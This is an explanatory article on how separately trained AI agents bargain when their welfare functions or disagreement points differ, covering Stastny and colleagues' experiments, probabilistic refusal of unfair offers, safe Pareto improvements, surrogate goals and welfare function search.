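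Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can fully solve this problem without an outside subsidy when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and a trade may or may not be worthwhile because their possible valuations overlap. No such procedure can make honesty optimal, leave neither side worse off for taking part, and complete every worthwhile trade. The result depends on that uncertainty. If both principals know that player 1's fallback is below 7 and player 2's is below 6.5, they already know that (7, 6.5) benefits them both and can adopt it without asking each other for exact figures.

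### Experiments with clashing welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues tested agents whose principals had trained them separately. They call it normative disagreement when the principals train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

Two of the four test environments, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems: a repeated version of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and a new version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time. Both players must step onto a "Cooperation" coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement" coin. The players earn the most in total by always sharing the Cooperation coins, but one of them benefits more. They can reduce this inequality by sometimes letting the one who benefits less take a Disagreement coin.

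The agents used two learning methods. In learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which has no explicit welfare function, each agent accounts for how its own update will change the other's next update. The other method, a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, closely follows Clifton's framework of cooperative and punishment policies. Its welfare function was either the sum of the players' rewards or an inequity-averse version, which subtracts a penalty for differences between their recent rewards.

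A score of 0 meant the agents failed to cooperate, and a score of 1 meant the outcome was optimal under at least one of the welfare functions in use. In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if their welfare functions matched, and much worse if the functions differed.

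The table gives the scores of separately trained tit-for-tat agents in the new Coin Game. Agents labeled "either" could switch between the two welfare functions.

| First agent's welfare function | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

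The same two welfare functions score 0.12 when assigned to the players in one order and 0.92 in the other, probably because the players' positions differ. The players clash if the one who benefits less from the Cooperation coins wants compensation and the other rejects it. If the welfare functions are swapped, neither player asks for more than the other will give, as when the principals in the example game swap baselines. Stastny and colleagues also saw tit-for-tat agents classify some attempts to follow a different welfare function as defection and punish them.

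The LOLA results for the new Coin Game are weaker evidence. Almost all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, so the experimenters labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". The tit-for-tat experiments are a cleaner test because the experimenters set the welfare functions directly.

Agents that assume different disagreement points can clash even when their principals choose the same welfare function. In their main text, Stastny and colleagues write the Nash welfare function as V1 · V2 and the egalitarian one as the smaller of V1 and V2, which sets the disagreement point at (0, 0). In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the Nash agreement is then (3, 1.5) and the egalitarian agreement is (2, 2). If the disagreement point is instead the security values, (4/3, 2/3), the egalitarian agreement moves to (2.44, 1.78), while the Nash agreement stays at (3,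 1.5).

The Nash agreement stays the same because player 1's payoff is 3 + d1/2 − d2, and d1/2 equals d2 at both baselines. Two Nash agents that used different baselines would therefore agree, but only by luck. Two egalitarian agents might not agree, even though both principals could truthfully say they had trained an egalitarian agent. If player 1 starts from the security values and player 2 starts from (0, 0), player 1 demands 2.44, which leaves 1.78 for player 2, but player 2 demands 2.

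In the negotiations reported in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), by contrast, pairs of different language models often did better than two copies of one model. When the agents' goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8 per cent of the best joint result, while pairs of copies reached 68.2 and 63.7 per cent. The advantage shrank as the agents' goals became more compatible. These models could talk to each other, and nobody had trained them to maximise a fixed welfare function, so the result does not contradict the earlier experiments.

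In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), language-model agents played repeated Bach or Stravinsky without knowing the payoffs in advance. Near the end of 200 rounds, agents using the study's PS-BR method played equilibrium actions 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the base model. However, the prompts specified a cooperative path, giving the agents a common target that agents with different disagreement points would not share.

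### Flexible agents and exploitation

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow more than one idea of cooperation. In their version of tit-for-tat, an agent starts with one welfare function from a set. If the other agent seems to be following a different function from the set, the first agent draws a new one at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in the set.

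In the new Coin Game, giving both welfare functions to the first agent raised the score of the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.91, and giving them to the second agent instead raised it to 0.69. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no welfare function in common. This method would help with different disagreement points only if the set included the same bargaining solution with several values of d.

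Flexible agents are easy to exploit. Suppose player 1 in the example game will accept the Nash agreement from either baseline, while player 2 insists on the baseline (4, 5). Player 1 adjusts its demand until they agree on (7, 6.5). If player 2 is the flexible one and player 1 insists on the baseline (4, 1), they agree on (11, 4.5). Each principal would like the other's agent to be flexible, but if both agents are stubborn, they fail to agree.

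Inflexible agents are also limited in what they can earn when they prefer different deals. Suppose each agent plays its part in the deal it prefers, and both deals are equilibria. Player 1 then cannot earn more than it would from player 2's preferred deal, because otherwise it could gain by deviating from that deal. The same argument applies to player 2. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the players can therefore earn at most (2, 1). A policy that did better against agents with other preferences would no longer be part of an equilibrium, so another agent could exploit it.

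The actual payoffs may be far below this limit. Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games, agents that punish permanently can hold each other at or below their minimax values because each mistakes the other's norm for a defection. The outcome (3, 1) in the example game is one such case.

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of Diplomacy so that players score points for territory they do not use to support armies. Most of the early language-model agents they tested, which used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, did well by disarming together but were highly exploitable. They measured welfare as a Nash product with every disagreement payoff set to zero.

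### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can be flexible without rewarding excessive demands. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a rule from Eliezer Yudkowsky for a game in which one player proposes a split of 10 units and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If an equal split is fair and the proposer asks for 6, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5, so it gains nothing by asking for 6. The responder doesn't always refuse, since the proposer may have made an honest mistake.

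In the example game, player 1 gets 4 if player 2 refuses and they both play D. Player 2 thinks that 7 is fair for player 1. If it accepts the demand for 11 with probability p, player 1 has nothing to gain from the demand when

11p + 4(1 − p) < 7, which means p < 3/7.

The rule removes player 1's gain but is a bad choice for player 2 here. Player 2 gets 4.5 if it accepts and 5 if it refuses. Accepting with a probability just under 3/7 gives it about 4.79 on average, so it should always refuse. The rule is more useful against a smaller demand. If player 1 asks for 9, leaving 5.5 for player 2, player 2 can accept with a probability just under 3/5. Player 1 then expects slightly less than 7, and player 2 expects about 5.3.

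If player 1 responded to refusals with H, player 2 would have a reason to accept (11, 4.5) sometimes. Refusal would then leave player 1 with 3 instead of 4, and the highest safe probability of accepting would rise to 1/2. But if player 2 accepted with probability 1/2 and player 1 actually played D after a refusal, player 1 would expect 7.5 from demanding 11. The rule therefore still requires player 2 to estimate player 1's no-deal payoff accurately.

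Player 2 must also make its random choice only once. If it chose again when player 1 repeated a refused demand for 9, the chance of acceptance would rise from 60 per cent to 84 per cent over two attempts.

The rule discourages unfair offers only if the proposer expects the responder to follow it. After an offer is made, refusing it may only cost the responder money. The article *ultimatum game* contrasts how two theories of rational choice handle this. Under evidential decision theory, the responder accepts even one dollar, because its answer comes too late to be evidence about what the proposer will offer. Under logical decision theory, the responder considers that the proposer may have predicted its answer before choosing the offer, so a policy of refusing low offers can earn it more money.

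Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) gives a version without random refusals. An agent may accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other agent also gets less than it would under the deal the first agent considers fair. If player 1 considers (9, 5.5) fair and player 2 considers (7, 6.5) fair, both can accept a deal slightly worse than (7, 5.5). Neither profits from its own view of fairness, and both do better than at (4, 5).

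In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers fair, which here means (7, 5.5). This is slightly better for player 2 than the 5.3 it expects from random refusals. Other commenters objected that a player's view of fairness would then affect only the other player's payoff, so a player could cut the other's share, or threaten to, without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by slightly reducing a player's own payoff for each step away from the other's idea of fairness, but it wastes more when the disagreement is honest.

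Neither version resolves the original conflict in the example game. If player 1 considers (11, 4.5) fair and player 2 considers (7, 6.5) fair, Armstrong's compromise is (7, 4.5), which gives player 2 less than its independent learning payoff of 5.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, whatever the original outcome would have been. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For example, two parties about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the damage of war without having to agree on who deserves the territory, though they would have to agree on each party's odds of winning the war.

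Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how to do this in a version of chicken without agreeing on any odds.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only player 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change the players' incentives, so they should make the same choices as before, and no outcome is worse for either of them. Both can therefore accept the change even if they disagree about who would have swerved.

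To produce the new payoffs, the players commit to an action and a payment for each result of a symbolic game, then play that game by choosing "dare" or "swerve". The original game also has an action, Concede, that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it alone. If only player 1 chooses the symbolic "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 units, which gives payoffs of (5, 3).

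An outside party can help if the players have no better joint outcome to use. Suppose chicken has the original payoffs above but no Concede action. The players' payoffs then total 6 in every outcome except the crash, where they total −18. The players can commit to avoiding the real crash and sell a contract that pays its holder 24 if both choose the symbolic "dare". A buyer who thinks the chance of this is 1 in 36 would pay up to 2/3 of a unit. The players share this payment and don't need to estimate the probability themselves.

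These methods help less in the example game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players never use a dominated action, such as C or H for player 1, which always give a lower payoff than D. The players then reach (4, 5) without a deal, which settles the dispute about H in player 2's favour. They still have to choose among many possible improvements on (4, 5), including (7, 6.5) and (9, 5.5). Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

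DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for agents that can read each other's source code. Each principal submits a program with a default way of bargaining and a procedure for renegotiating:

1. The programs work out what their defaults would do against each other.
2. If the result is inefficient, each program names a set of improvements it would accept. This set can depend on the other program.
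3. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs follow their defaults.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, each principal is willing to use a program that guarantees each player at least the payoff from that player's least favourite efficient outcome. This pair of payoffs is the Pareto meet minimum. A principal can safely offer the other side improvements up to this minimum, because the other side should not expect to gain by bargaining harder in response. A more generous offer might encourage the other side to hold out. The guarantee cannot be higher, because players with some beliefs consistent with the assumptions have no reason to offer more.

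In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the Pareto meet minimum is (2, 1), well above the (0, 0) the players get if they fail to match. In the example game, the minimum is (2, 4), because the frontier runs from (2, 8) to (12, 4). If a clash would lead to (3, 1), renegotiation raises player 2's payoff to at least 4 while player 1 keeps at least 3. If a clash would lead to (4, 5), both players already get more than the minimum, so the guarantee adds nothing. The guarantee therefore protects the players from the worst failures without ensuring that they reach a good deal.

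Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton assume in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that agents commit to their programs independently, that every commitment is perfectly credible, and that everyone knows all the payoffs. They also assume the principals believe that willingness to renegotiate will not make anyone bargain more aggressively. Because everyone must know the payoffs, the theorem does not cover principals who conceal their fallbacks, although Macé and colleagues expect that it can be extended to private information.

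A later research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk questions some of these assumptions. An agent must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, not just how it responds to the actual one. The agenda also says that the published algorithm needs revision because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which other agents could exploit. Protection from conflict can also encourage higher demands. If a clash harms player 2 less than before, player 2 has less reason to lower its demand of 6.5. Player 1 might therefore agree to renegotiate only if it can verify that player 2 would have made the same demand without the procedure.

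Other proposals require less access to code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that the players can verify afterwards. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the principal values. For example, an agent might care as much about stopping others from burning their own money as about protecting its principal. Others can then threaten the agent by threatening to burn their own money, and carrying out that threat does not harm the principal. Fine-tuning and scaffolding (extra software around the model) produced the intended response more precisely than prompting did.

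In the example game, a surrogate goal could let player 1 make a threat that is as effective as H but does not reduce player 2's true payoff. The deal would then still be (10.5, 4.75), so player 2 would be protected from the threat's harm if talks failed but would not get better terms.

### Searching over welfare functions

An agent that meets the same kind of partner repeatedly can learn which welfare function works best. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, note that methods such as LOLA approximate a Stackelberg strategy, in which an agent assumes that the other will observe its choice and respond as well as it can. In chicken, the best choice under that assumption is to drive straight. If both players do, they crash and each gets −100.

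In Welfare Function Search (WelFuSe), an agent treats its choice of welfare function as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The options are the agent's own reward, the smaller of the two agents' rewards, and the negative of the difference between them. In each episode, the agent picks one, trains a policy to maximise it, and records its own reward. It then resets the policy and becomes more likely to pick the options that earned it the most.

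In chicken, a WelFuSe agent learned to maximise its own reward against a naive learner, which follows its own gradient. It did as well as an agent that had always pursued its own reward. When two WelFuSe agents played each other, they learned to use the other two welfare functions and avoided crashing. The WelFuSe results are averages over only five random seeds.

A selfish agent can gain from using a welfare function that includes the other agent's reward. In another test, the Tandem Game, two agents that each maximised their own reward both got −30, while two egalitarian agents both got 0. When only one agent was egalitarian, the egalitarian agent got −11.24 and the selfish one got −6.24. Each agent was better off using the egalitarian function, whichever function the other used.

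None of the three welfare functions contains a disagreement point, but principals could add the Nash function with several values of d to the list. In the example game, player 1 would learn to use d = (4, 5) against a player 2 that always refused less than 6.5, since player 1 would get 7 by demanding 7 but only 4 by demanding 11. Against a player 2 that accepted anything above its security value of 1, player 1 would learn to demand 11. This search finds the baseline that gives the agent the highest payoff against a particular partner, whether or not that baseline is fair. It also requires many episodes, so it is unsuitable for one-time negotiations or those in which a single failure would be very damaging.

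The search also affects how often player 2 should refuse unfair demands. If player 2 accepts a demand for 9 just under 60 per cent of the time, player 1 averages almost exactly 7 whether it demands 9 or 7, and may take a long time to learn that 7 is better. If player 2 accepts only 40 per cent of the time, player 1 averages 6 from demanding 9, so the difference is much easier to detect. When player 1 demands 9, accepting less often lowers player 2's own average only from about 5.3 to 5.2.
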